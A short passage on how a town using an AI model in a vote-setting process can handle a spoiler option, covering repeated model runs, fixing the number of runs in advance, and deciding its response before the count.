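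If the model caused the problem, the town can repeat that step without the spoiler, ideally before residents vote. But someone could keep repeating it until they like the answer. Even if a model changes its first choice in only 1% of identical calls, as Jev did, 20 repeats have about an 18% chance of producing at least one different winner. The town should set the number of runs in advance and use all the results. If the repeated step writes new options, the town has to run the tests again, because one of those options could also be a spoiler.

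Repeating a step that involves people is harder, because residents can't forget a proposal they have seen. New participants avoid this problem, but their preferences may differ from the first group's, and a small town may not have enough of them.

The town should decide before the vote how it will respond and what kind of change would trigger that response, because after the count everyone will know which side a second vote would help.
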